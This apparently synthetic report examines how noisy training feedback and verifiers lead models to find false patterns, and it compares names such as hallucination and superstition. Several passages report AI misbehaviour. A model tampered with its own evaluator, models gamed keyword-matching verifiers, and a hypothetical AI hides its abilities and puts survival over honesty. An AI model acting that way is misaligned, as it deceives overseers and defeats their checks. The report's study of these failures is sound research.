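# How feedback errors lead trained models to find structure in noise

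## Noise, structure and feedback in training

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers train it by showing it examples or scoring its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the program until its output comes closer to the examples or earns better scores. Training works because models pick up regularities, but sometimes a model picks up, or reports, a regularity that does not exist.

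Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave several models short series of integers and asked them to explain the regularity in each. One randomly generated series was 2, 33, 9, 25, 51. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replied that the sequence alternates between adding 31 and subtracting 24. This rule fits the first two steps, but the next number should then be 40 (9 + 31), and the series has 25.

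The reply is plainly wrong, but it does not show what caused the error. Possible causes include faulty feedback during training and the wording of the request, which presupposed a pattern.

### What counts as a pattern

One might answer that GPT-4.1 merely chose the wrong rule, because a correct one is always available. A polynomial with five coefficients can pass through any five points. For this series, with n as the position and C(n−1, k) as the number of ways to choose k things from n−1, it is

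a(n) = 2 + 31·C(n−1, 1) − 55·C(n−1, 2) + 95·C(n−1, 3) − 125·C(n−1, 4).

The formula reproduces all five numbers and predicts −68 as the sixth, but it has five constants, all calculated from those same five numbers. Any other five numbers would have yielded a formula of the same kind, so we learn nothing about this series from finding one.

Saying that data have a pattern therefore usually means that they have a description shorter than the data, which is a stronger requirement than that some formula fits. The series 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 meets it because "start at 8 and keep adding 1" is short, and stays almost as short if the series runs to a thousand terms. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and data have more structure the further this length falls below the length of the data.

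Random data almost never have a description much shorter than the data themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁺¹ binary descriptions that are at least c digits shorter, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ⁻¹ can have such a description. For a saving of at least ten digits, that is fewer than one in 512.

The definition is less clear-cut for short data, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. This effect is negligible for a long string but not for five numbers. For the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, OpenAI's o3 proposed two interleaved progressions, in which the odd positions fall by 27 and the even positions rise by 24. Ishikawa and colleagues accepted this rule as valid because nothing in the series contradicts it. But the rule needs two starting values and two step sizes to account for five numbers, and it must also state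 how the progressions interleave, so it saves little or nothing over listing the series. A rule of this form will fit about one in 200 random series by luck, since it only requires the first, third and fifth numbers to be evenly spaced.

There is also no general procedure for finding a string's shortest description, so although a proposed rule can be checked in seconds, it is usually impossible to prove that an arbitrary string has no pattern. Experimenters avoid this problem by generating the random input themselves.

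Noise is variation that carries no information about the thing to be learned or judged, so what counts as noise depends on the purpose. The slant of someone's handwriting is noise when a machine reads postcodes, but a forensic examiner can use it as evidence. Similarly, the length of an answer may be highly regular and still be noise when judging whether the answer is correct. A spurious pattern is a regularity that a model acts on or asserts although the evidence does not support it.

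### Why a wide search always finds something

Suppose an analyst lists 100 features of some answers, none of them related to correctness, and tests each at the 5% level, the convention under which an unrelated feature passes one time in twenty. On average five features will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

*Caveat emptor* (2019), a critique of big-data methods in human development, warns of this danger when analysts test many hypotheses on one data set. The standard remedy is to lower the significance threshold in proportion to the number of tests. With 100 independent tests, a threshold of 0.05% per test reduces the chance of any false finding to about 4.9%. This remedy requires knowing how many candidates were considered, and ordinary training produces no such count.

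Some regularities are unavoidable in very large data sets. Among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Ramsey theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such guarantees, including those for larger patterns. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017) applies it to data mining and argues that a large enough database must contain correlations of any chosen form, even if dice or coin flips produced the data. *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data* (2017) offers a test for how many correlations a data set must show before some of them must be genuine. For all but the simplest patterns, the theorem applies only to enormous data sets, so the correlations that matter for trained models are probably those that arise by ordinary chance.

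That effect carries over to training. If a trainer rewards four of eight answers to one question at random, a feature that appears in exactly four of the eight has a 1/70 chance of matching the rewards perfectly. If the answers differ in 100 such features, independently of one another, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 76%. In that batch, the trainer will appear to be rewarding the matching feature, such as bulleted lists. The next batch will favour something else, and over a long run these random effects on the model tend to cancel. Whether they cancel in a real run depends on the training algorithm and the length of the run.

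### How a language model is trained

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers collect a large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. No one grades the predictions at this stage, because the text supplies the right answers. Training therefore treats a misprint or a false statement as a right answer too. Other text, such as a serial number, may be correct but impossible to predict from what comes before it.

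The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

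Supervised fine-tuning is the first of those later stages. Developers gather sample answers, and the model learns to predict them token by token, as it did with ordinary text. The sample answers are the feedback at this stage, so an error is a sample answer that the trainer would not have wanted. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such data can be uneven in quality and diversity.

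In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. In the common version, the modelled probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are their scores. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers replace the human raters with another language model.

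Errors at this stage can come from both the rater, who may mark the wrong answer as better, and the reward model, which is trained on a limited number of comparisons and may wrongly score answers unlike those in its training data. Lambert describes the data as noisier than at the other stages and the reward as at best a proxy for what the trainer wants. One known side effect is length bias, a tendency towards longer answers.

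Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, which marks each answer right or wrong. The verifier checks mathematics by comparing the final answer with a key, and code by running tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Mellum 2, counts this as an advantage because the team did not have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

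A widely used algorithm for this stage, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to one question and compares each with the rest of its group. An answer with reward r receives the advantage

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and the algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the key reads "1/2" and the model's four answers are "1/2", "0.5", "2" and "3". A correct verifier gives rewards of 1, 1, 0, 0 and advantages of +1, +1, −1, −1. A verifier that only compares strings of characters rejects "0.5". The advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. One wrong mark has changed the update for all four answers, and it now pushes the model away from "0.5" exactly as hard as from "3".

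Such mistakes are common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of them and located four points of entry:

- The answer key may be wrong, as it is for 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems.
- The software that extracts and compares answers may have the wrong settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted anywhere from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the key.
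- The check itself may be weak. Deliberate attackers found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and some language models used as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.
- The model may be able to tamper with the verifier. One small model that could overwrite its own evaluator ended up exploiting it 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems.

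### Random and systematic error

The rate of feedback errors matters less than whether they depend on what the model does. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given whether the answer is actually correct, it does not depend on the question or the answer's wording, and systematic if it does. For example, a verifier that misreads one mark in ten by accident makes random errors, while one that approves anything containing a certain word makes systematic errors, and a model can learn to use that word.

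The effect of random error on the average reward is easy to work out. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe a verifier by its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. With both at 20%, a wrong answer earns 0.2 on average and a right one 0.8. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.6, but it still points the right way. In general the gap is

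J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

When J is zero, as when a coin flip decides every reward, the feedback carries no information about correctness. Researchers who use such feedback on purpose call it a spurious reward. When J is negative, wrong answers earn more reward than right ones.

This simple account predicts slower learning for any positive J, and much of the evidence that Gupta and Joshi collected agrees with it. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when experimenters flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. A model may also memorise a random labelling error if the wrong label stays attached to the same example throughout training, because the error is repeated on every pass.

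Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of systematic verifier errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In two runs, the verifier made the same kind of false-positive error, accepting any answer that contained a keyword, which was "Certainly" in one run and "python" in the other. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. With "python", the model began writing code-like text followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. Systematic error did less damage when the verifier wrongly rejected correct answers in a particular format, because the model stopped using that format and then learned to do the sums.

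In these runs, the word "Certainly" was noise with respect to arithmetic, but it predicted reward well. The model learned a real regularity in the feedback that the trainer had introduced unintentionally. Random errors create no such regularity, so a lasting habit must come from a chance run of rewards, memorised mistakes, or the training algorithm itself. An explanation that fits one kind of error therefore needs separate evidence before it is applied to the other.

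### False alarms and the readiness to report

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, and psychologists later adopted it. It classifies reports of whether a pattern is present as hits, misses, false alarms or correct rejections.

| | Pattern present | Pattern absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Model reports a pattern** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Model reports none** | Miss | Correct rejection |

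GPT-4.1's rule for 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 was a false alarm. The same table applies to verifiers if a correct answer takes the place of the pattern. Accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) is a false alarm, rejecting a correct one (a false negative) is a miss, and J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

A model can raise too many false alarms for two quite different reasons. It may be unable to tell patterned input from random input, which is a lack of sensitivity. Or it may tell them apart tolerably well and still be too ready to say "pattern", which is a matter of its response criterion. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, the usual estimates are

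d′ = z(H) − z(F) for sensitivity, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] for the criterion,

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A negative c means a readiness to report.

One hypothetical model has 90% hits and 40% false alarms, and another has 60% hits and 10% false alarms. Given equal numbers of patterned and random inputs, both are right 75% of the time. Their discrimination is also the same, with a d′ of about 1.53, but their criteria are −0.51 and +0.51 respectively. Better discrimination would help either model, but only the first needs to report patterns less readily.

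Real models differ in this way. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on a test of when to call an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. Adjusting a model's internal activations also shifted its criterion, with no significant change in sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the same measures to refusals of unsafe requests, reports that a model's standing instructions mostly move its criterion. Both studies show that a change of wording or setting can alter how often a model answers yes without making it better or worse at telling cases apart, though neither study concerns imaginary patterns.

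An experiment that uses only random input measures F but not H, so it cannot separate the two explanations. A model that reports a rule for everything looks the same as one that can tell structure from noise but reports rules slightly too readily. Even when both rates are known, c reflects every source of bias toward one answer, including a simple preference for the word "No", which Dong and colleagues found in some of their models.

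### Three places for a spurious pattern

Training can put a spurious pattern into a model's parameters. The "Certainly" habit is an example, and it affects answers to questions that have nothing to do with the word. To show that a feedback error caused such a habit, an experimenter has to change the feedback, retrain the model and compare the two versions.

It can also appear in what a model asserts about an input, as with the alternating 31 and 24. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the term "illusory pattern perception" from psychology, where it means inferring relationships where none exist. In people, this tendency is also called apophenia. Tests of this kind require inputs whose origin the experimenter controls but no retraining, so they reveal little about causes. A model could give a false rule for a number series after training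 with noisy or flawless rewards, or because the question was awkwardly worded.

People studying a model can also find structure in noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the fish's brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model, after setting its parameters at random. When this untrained network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its internal signals correlated with whether a review was favourable.

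Correcting for the number of tests resolves that example. The paper's harder cases survive the correction because random networks preserve a good deal of information about their input. For these, the paper proposes running the same analysis on a randomised network and checking whether the trained one does any better. People who look only at a model's outputs can also mistake what they find. Someone who saw "Certainly!" at the start of every answer might conclude that the model was eager to please, when in that experiment the verifier had been rewarding the word.

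## What researchers have called the failure

This failure has no settled name. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually name a bad regularity after how a model learned it. Psychologists, and AI researchers who borrow from psychiatry, name it after the behaviour an observer sees. The names overlap in meaning but are not interchangeable, and several imply a cause that nobody has tested.

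### Patterns that a model learns

A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and therefore does better on those examples than on new ones from the same source. Researchers usually measure this by the gap between the two error rates. The polynomial fitted to five random numbers is an extreme case, and a memorised labelling error is another. Overfitting does not cover a regularity that holds equally well in new examples, such as the "Certainly" habit, which earns about as much reward on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones.

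The term "spurious correlation" can describe this failure. The statistician Karl Pearson used it in 1897 for the correlation that appears when two unrelated quantities are divided by the same third quantity. In machine learning it now usually means that a feature accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no bearing on it. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, a classifier may learn to look for grass. But many writers also use the term for correlations that arose by chance. More data would expose a chance correlation, whereas more photographs of the same sort would only confirm the link between cows and grass. The term alone therefore does not show whether the feedback errors were random or systematic.

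"Shortcut learning" is a narrower term. Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who gave the term its current meaning in 2020, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach. A shortcut has to improve results during training, as the "Certainly" habit did. A habit that came from a few chance rewards would not qualify, since it would soon stop getting more reward than the alternatives.

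Superstition is the better name for a habit learned from rewards that are unrelated to the behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner applied the term in 1948 to pigeons that developed repetitive movements while receiving food at fixed intervals, whatever they did. None of the other names in this group requires the reward to be unrelated to the behaviour. Superstition does, so the term does not apply to a model that misreads a number series unless someone shows that random rewards taught it to do so.

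### Patterns that a model asserts

In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon described the *idola tribus*, or idols of the tribe, errors he attributed to human nature in general. One of them is supposing that the world contains more order than it does, and Ishikawa and colleagues borrowed the name for their paper on random number series. The label is imprecise for this failure in trained models because Bacon's "tribe" is the human race, and because the term also covers clinging to an opinion once adopted and believing what one would like to be true.

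Illusory pattern perception has an exact definition. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* compares how strongly a person or model takes a relation to hold (E_M) with how strongly the evidence supports it (E_evid):

illusory pattern perception = E_M − E_evid.

A positive result means that the model infers a stronger relation than the evidence supports. This includes finding a relation in random data and treating weak evidence as proof. It excludes habits such as starting every answer with "Certainly", because the model isn't claiming that things are related.

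Experimenters have to estimate E_M from ratings or choices. E_evid can be harder to determine. It is zero when a random-number generator supplied the data, but it is less clear in one of the paper's scenarios, where an administrator notices a sudden jump in emails between the boss and a coworker and then fails to get a promotion. The question is to what extent the coworker may be connected with the missed promotion. The paper treats 4 on a seven-point scale, which stands for "uncertain", as the answer the evidence supports. Someone who considers the emails slight evidence of a connection would choose 5, and a model that also chose 5 would show an illusion by the paper's standard but not by that person's.

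### Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection

The most elaborate name comes from *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), a catalogue of 32 AI disorders, each with an English and a Latin name. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy (2018) had called for such a catalogue in *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI*, modelled on the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). They expected advanced AI to become as hard to analyse as a biological mind, and hoped that psychiatry's more abstract descriptions would help. They also imagined treatments, with retraining as behavioural therapy and the manipulation of reward signals as medication.

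Their entry for imaginary patterns is Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection, or *Reticulatio Spuriata*. Its core symptoms are "False causal pattern-seeking; attributing meaning to random associations; conspiracy-like narratives". These symptoms can occur separately. When o3 explained a random series as two interleaved progressions, it arguably attributed meaning to a random association, but it made no causal claim and produced nothing like a conspiracy theory. A model that blames a real power cut on a secret plot does produce a conspiracy narrative, but the event it explains is not random data.

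Watson and Hessami list "Apophenia in data; novelty bias" among the training factors for Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection. The first presumably means human writing that finds false patterns, such as conspiracy literature. They do not explain where the novelty bias comes from, though rewards are one possible source. They do not list mistaken feedback for this condition, although they list rewards for several others. For example, they trace Synthetic Confabulation partly to RLHF that favours plausibility, and repetitive reasoning loops to rewards for verbosity. They call Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection "reinforceable" and expect it to escalate if something reinforces it, which gives feedback a role in strengthening the condition but not in starting it.

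The closest example of a pattern created by feedback is hypothetical. An AI system wrongly connects its own safety shutdowns with certain harmless questions from users, develops an aversion to those questions, hides its ability to answer them, and eventually decides that its survival matters more than honesty. The first step is a chance association between an event and a consequence, much like a superstition. The later steps require far more than a chance association, and nobody has observed the full sequence.

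Their example from observation is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in February 2023. They report that it formed unwarranted emotional attachments and asserted conspiracies after minimal prompting. The conspiracies fit the definition, but the attachments have little to do with patterns and also appear in the same table as an example of a different disorder, Parasitic Hyperempathy.

Watson and Hessami describe their scheme as "unequivocally analogical, not literal" and do not claim that machines suffer or have experiences. They defend the borrowed vocabulary as familiar, easy to share across professions and useful for anticipating new failures. Elsewhere they suggest that the syndromes are "not merely metaphorical", because the syndromes might correspond to breakdowns between layers in a proposed model of how language models work. The two positions are compatible, since a metaphorical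 name can refer to a real mechanism, but Watson and Hessami offer no measurements from inside a model to show that their names do.

### What the pilot measured

Watson and Hessami also tested whether people could apply the names consistently. They gave 20 short vignettes of real incidents to 12 professional colleagues, a quarter of whom rated themselves as novices and a quarter as experts. The raters had to pick one of three disorders for each vignette. On average, a rater agreed with the most popular answer 83.8% of the time. For one pair of experts, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.70.

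Both figures need a baseline. Each rater's own vote helps to decide which answer is modal, so 12 people choosing at random among three options would still agree with the modal answer about 48% of the time. The result is well above that, but 83.8% is less impressive than it would be if guessing scored zero. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate that chance would produce. If p_e is one in three, a kappa of 0.70 means that the experts agreed on 16 of the 20 vignettes. With so few vignettes, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.96. The sample also included three experts, who make three possible pairs, and the article gives a kappa for only one.

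Some vignettes gave away the answer. One ends with researchers concluding that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of its three options is "Lies about its own reasoning process". Raters also had no way to reject all three disorders, which is a serious problem in the vignette about Knight Capital, a firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading code. Raters had to decide whether the code detected false patterns, degraded into chaos or pursued the opposite of its goals. They could not choose the obvious answer, that the code had a bug, even though Watson and Hessami define a synthetic pathology as going beyond "isolated errors or simple bugs".

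Agreement among raters shows that they understand the names in the same way, which they could do even if the names did not correspond to real conditions. A dozen readers of one astrology manual might agree perfectly about which star sign suits each of 20 character sketches. To validate Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection, researchers would have to show that cases with that label have a common cause, respond to a common remedy or predict one another. For example, models that invent rules for random numbers might also be quicker to pick up habits from random rewards. The pilot tested nothing of this kind, and Watson and Hessami say that their categories still need extensive empirical testing.

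### "Good morning"

One vignette tests the label directly, using an October 2017 case in which Facebook's translation software rendered an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and police arrested the person who had posted it. The vignette given to raters describes the system as having "hallucinated hostile intent from a benign phrase" and calls this "an apophenic causal leap". The raters' options include Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection, described as "Sees false patterns; AI conspiracy theories". The article does not report how many raters chose it, and the wording would have made a high number hard to interpret.

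The incident is hard to describe as apophenia. Slate (2014) quotes Peter Brugger, the Swiss psychologist whom it credits with introducing the term into English, on the tendency "to see order in random configurations". The post was an ordinary greeting rather than a random configuration, and the software replaced its meaning with a different one. The software did not draw any connection between events, causal or otherwise. It also could not have reported finding no meaning, because a translation program has to return some Hebrew for whatever Arabic it receives. The police were the ones who inferred hostile intent, and they did so from a false translation.

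"Translation error" is therefore the better label. The vignette also describes only one output, whereas Watson and Hessami require a persistent pattern. More evidence could justify a different label. If the software had produced threats from random strings of Arabic letters, it would have been finding content in noise. If its training texts had happened to pair an irrelevant spelling with violent phrases, it would have learned a spurious correlation. One bad translation isn't enough to tell whether either of these happened or whether the error had one of many more ordinary causes.

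### Hallucination and confabulation

The vignette's other verb, "hallucinated", is by far the most common word for a language model's false statements. The essay *Just noise in the neurons* (von Csefalvay, 2025) tentatively traces it to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade on enlarging small pictures of faces. Their software was meant to invent detail that the small picture did not contain, and the word came to mean a fault only later.

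*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* distinguishes hallucination, in which individual statements are false, from illusory pattern perception, in which the evidence does not support a claimed relation between things. The second can occur even when every individual statement is accurate. In o3's interleaved progressions, for example, the arithmetic is right and only the claim to have found the regularity is unwarranted. An invented birthplace is a hallucination without a pattern. GPT-4.1's alternating rule is both a hallucination and an illusory pattern, since it does not fit the series. Other researchers do not make this distinction. *From human apophenia research to AI hallucination mitigation*, a summary of research on false-positive perceptions and beliefs in people, suggests that similar interactions between generating and checking may underlie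 "hallucination" or confabulation in language models. This is a hypothesis about a shared mechanism, and using one name for both errors would make it harder to test.

One objection to "hallucination" is that psychiatry already uses the word for something else. In *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), von Csefalvay cites the two standard diagnostic manuals, the DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, which both describe hallucinations as perception-like experiences. He argues that a language model has no senses and no experience that could go wrong in this way. He adds that the word falsely suggests that the model normally reports what it sees and occasionally slips, when it produces true and false sentences by the same process. He also considers the usage unfair to people who live with real hallucinations, and proposes saying instead that the model is "wrong".

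Some researchers prefer "confabulation", which avoids the reference to perception. In neurology, it means producing false memories without intending to deceive. Even *An Echo Chamber of One*, a paper about patients, describes chatbots' outputs as "confabulated". Von Csefalvay finds the word no better, because in everyday use it comes close to meaning lying and in clinical use it implies a cognitive defect. Terms for psychosis attract the same criticism. Some writers describe a chatbot as passing on a delusion that it shares with its user. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) calls this attribution of psychosis to the AI a "peculiar anthropomorphization".

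Watson and Hessami respond to this objection by conceding that the terms are not literally true and defending them as metaphors. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) disputes the objection. It defines psychopathology by the structure of a computation instead of by what the subject feels, and reports signs of such structures that are more pronounced in larger models. It does not conclude that the models are in distress. If the paper's definition is acceptable, a machine could have a disorder without having experiences, but the objection would still apply to "hallucination", which by definition refers to an experience.

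The objection to the word is sound, but the proposed replacement, "wrong", is too broad. It applies equally to a misprint, a faulty sum and an imaginary law of nature. Von Csefalvay also goes too far in saying that a hallucinating model has nothing wrong with it and has not been "wrongly trained". The model with the "Certainly" habit had been wrongly trained, because its verifier was faulty. A model that always picks the most probable next token uses no randomness and can still make false statements, so he is also mistaken in suggesting that such statements are simply a result of randomness in generating text.

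### Classifying by cause

Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, proposes classifying model failures by cause, so that their names show where the fault lies. He compares the term "hallucination" to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham's grouping of fevers by their timing, which put malaria and typhoid together although they need different treatments. One model may state falsehoods because its training data contained factual errors, and another because its instructions press it to answer even when it is unsure. Jeong calls the trained model the Core and its instructions and surroundings the Shell, so the first fault lies in the Core and the second in the Shell.

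The distinction is useful for feedback errors. A model trained with a verifier that rewards "Certainly" and a model instructed to begin every answer with "Certainly" would produce identical answers, but deleting the instruction would fix only the instructed model.

Jeong claims more for the medical framework than Watson and Hessami do. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) says it rests on a "structural isomorphism" rather than an analogy, meaning that doctors and engineers both have to maintain a complex system whose inner states they cannot see directly. This shared problem justifies borrowing medicine's procedures but does not support any particular diagnosis, and in *M-CARE* he accordingly treats disease names such as "delusion" as analogies.

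*M-CARE* describes 20 cases in five categories. Seven of them belong to a category for side effects of RLHF, which Jeong says rewards the appearance of competence over actual competence. In this report's terms, that would be systematic error. There is no category for random error. The case whose title sounds most relevant, "Persistent Delusion Under Feedback", concerns a model that was instructed to act as a merchant and kept to the role through 540 contrary signals from its environment. That feedback arrived while the model was in use, not as rewards during training, and the model failed by ignoring information, which is nearly the opposite of finding it in noise.

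The scheme's weakness is that someone has to know the cause of a failure before assigning it a category. Five of the seven RLHF cases come from the observations of a single AI agent, Hazel_OC, and Jeong gives them the lowest of his four grades of evidence. In one case, the agent received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days and never asked for clarification. The agent attributed this to RLHF penalising displays of uncertainty, but nobody retrained the model to check. An instruction to ask for clarification prevented any rework during a ten-day trial, but an instruction can suppress a habit whatever its origin. Until someone does the retraining, the explanation could itself be a pattern that the agent has read into its own behaviour.

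In Jeong's best-supported case, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. Without special instructions, they both cooperated in about 95% of rounds, and with competitive instructions, mutual betrayal became the dominant pattern. Jeong changed only the instructions, so he could attribute the shift to them. He acknowledged that isolating RLHF's contribution to the original cooperative habit would require comparing models before and after that training.

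Sometimes changing the input is not enough either. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) considers an agent that keeps working for an outcome that has lost its value. The cause may be poor control over its goals or an excessively strong habit. The agent's behaviour might match the habit account merely because its training text describes how habits work. The paper therefore proposes silencing the internal pathway from the cue to the response to see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome again, as the habit account predicts. To run this test, researchers must be able to tell the agent's goal-directed and habitual components apart.

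### Four cases under each name

The following cases are invented:

- **Proverb.** A coin flip decides every reward in a training run, and the model comes to end its answers with a proverb. Runs with fresh coin flips do not produce the habit.
- **Layout.** A faulty verifier accepts any answer in the form of a table. Every run with this verifier produces a model that answers in tables.
- **Coin flips.** A model receives a list of 20 coin flips, quotes them all correctly and explains that the person tossing the coin was growing tired.
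- **Birthplace.** A model gives the wrong birthplace for a novelist.

We can tell whether the names for causes apply to the proverb and the layout, because someone has rerun the training in those cases, but we can't yet tell for the other two. The names for behaviour are more useful for the coin flips and the birthplace. They are of little use for the acquired habits, in which the model asserts nothing.

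| Name | Proverb | Layout | Coin flips | Birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overfitting** | Yes | No | Cause unknown | Cause unknown |
| **Spurious correlation** | Yes, by chance | Yes, a dependable one | Cause unknown | Cause unknown |
| **Shortcut learning** | No | Yes | Cause unknown | Cause unknown |
| **Superstition** | Yes | No | Cause unknown | Cause unknown |
| **Idola tribus; illusory pattern perception** | No | No | Yes | No |
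| **Hallucination; confabulation** | No | No | Disputed: the flips are right, the story has no support | Yes |
| **Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection** | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if the behaviour persists | No |
| **Jeong's classification** | Core | Core | Core or Shell | Core or Shell |

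## Learning from labels that carry no information

Training a network on random labels is the most direct way to see what it does with noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and birds. They gave each of the 50,000 training photographs a random class and kept that label fixed throughout training. One image classifier learned to give the assigned label for 100% of them, but it classified only 9.78% of 10,000 new photographs correctly, about the same as random guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training photographs, but it got 85.75% of the new ones right.

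The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network trained on random labels fitted 95.20% of them and scored 0.11% on new photographs, where guessing would score 0.1%. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small factor.

### Why a perfect fit is not a rule

A list of 50,000 random labels with ten possible values takes about 166,000 bits to write down. Almost no such list has a much shorter description, so there was no rule for the network to find. With about 1.65 million parameters, the network could have stored the entire list using about a tenth of a bit per parameter.

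*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that separate networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels gave substantially different answers on unseen images. If the labels had followed a rule, the networks could have learned it and would then have agreed about new images.

It is debatable whether memorising a list of labels counts as finding structure in noise, because the network has not learned a general rule that could be wrong. But it still has to assign every new photograph to a class, and nothing in its training supports the choice. If there is a spurious pattern, it is in those assignments, and it varies from one network to the next.

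*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks trained on randomly labeled images still learned properties of the images. This could help or hurt when the networks were later trained on a real task.

These experiments also ruled out the explanation that networks usually do well on new data because they can only represent fairly simple rules. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network limited in that way would have failed to fit the random labels. A good fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that the data contain a pattern, just as the polynomial through five random numbers was no evidence of one.

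### Shared patterns before exceptions

Real training data usually contain both correct and incorrect labels. Suppose 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 are replaced with a class picked at random. About 64% of the cat photographs will still be labelled "cat", since a random pick is sometimes right, and each of the other nine classes will get about 4%. A network that has learned only what cats look like will match about 64% of the cats' training labels, yet it may classify new, correctly labelled cats very accurately. It can improve its training score only by memorising the exceptions, and memorising that one cat is a "ship" may make it misclassify similar cats.

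Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the rest. As accuracy fell, a growing share of images lay so close to a boundary between classes that a tiny change to their pixels would change the network's answer. This suggests that the network was forming more complex boundaries to fit the random labels.

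The obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak. Locating the peak does not even require clean labels. If a fraction ρ of the held-back labels are random, a network with true accuracy a will appear to have accuracy

(1 − ρ)a + ρ/10,

so the best version still tends to come out on top. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports a loss of only 0.8 percentage points in one comparison that used 1,000 noisy held-back labels to decide when to stop. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slowed memorisation without much harm to learning from real labels.

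More recent work suggests that the advice to stop training early applies in fewer cases. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) finds the familiar decline with further training in smaller or shallower image networks, but essentially none in large, deep ones, which did best after memorising every bad label.

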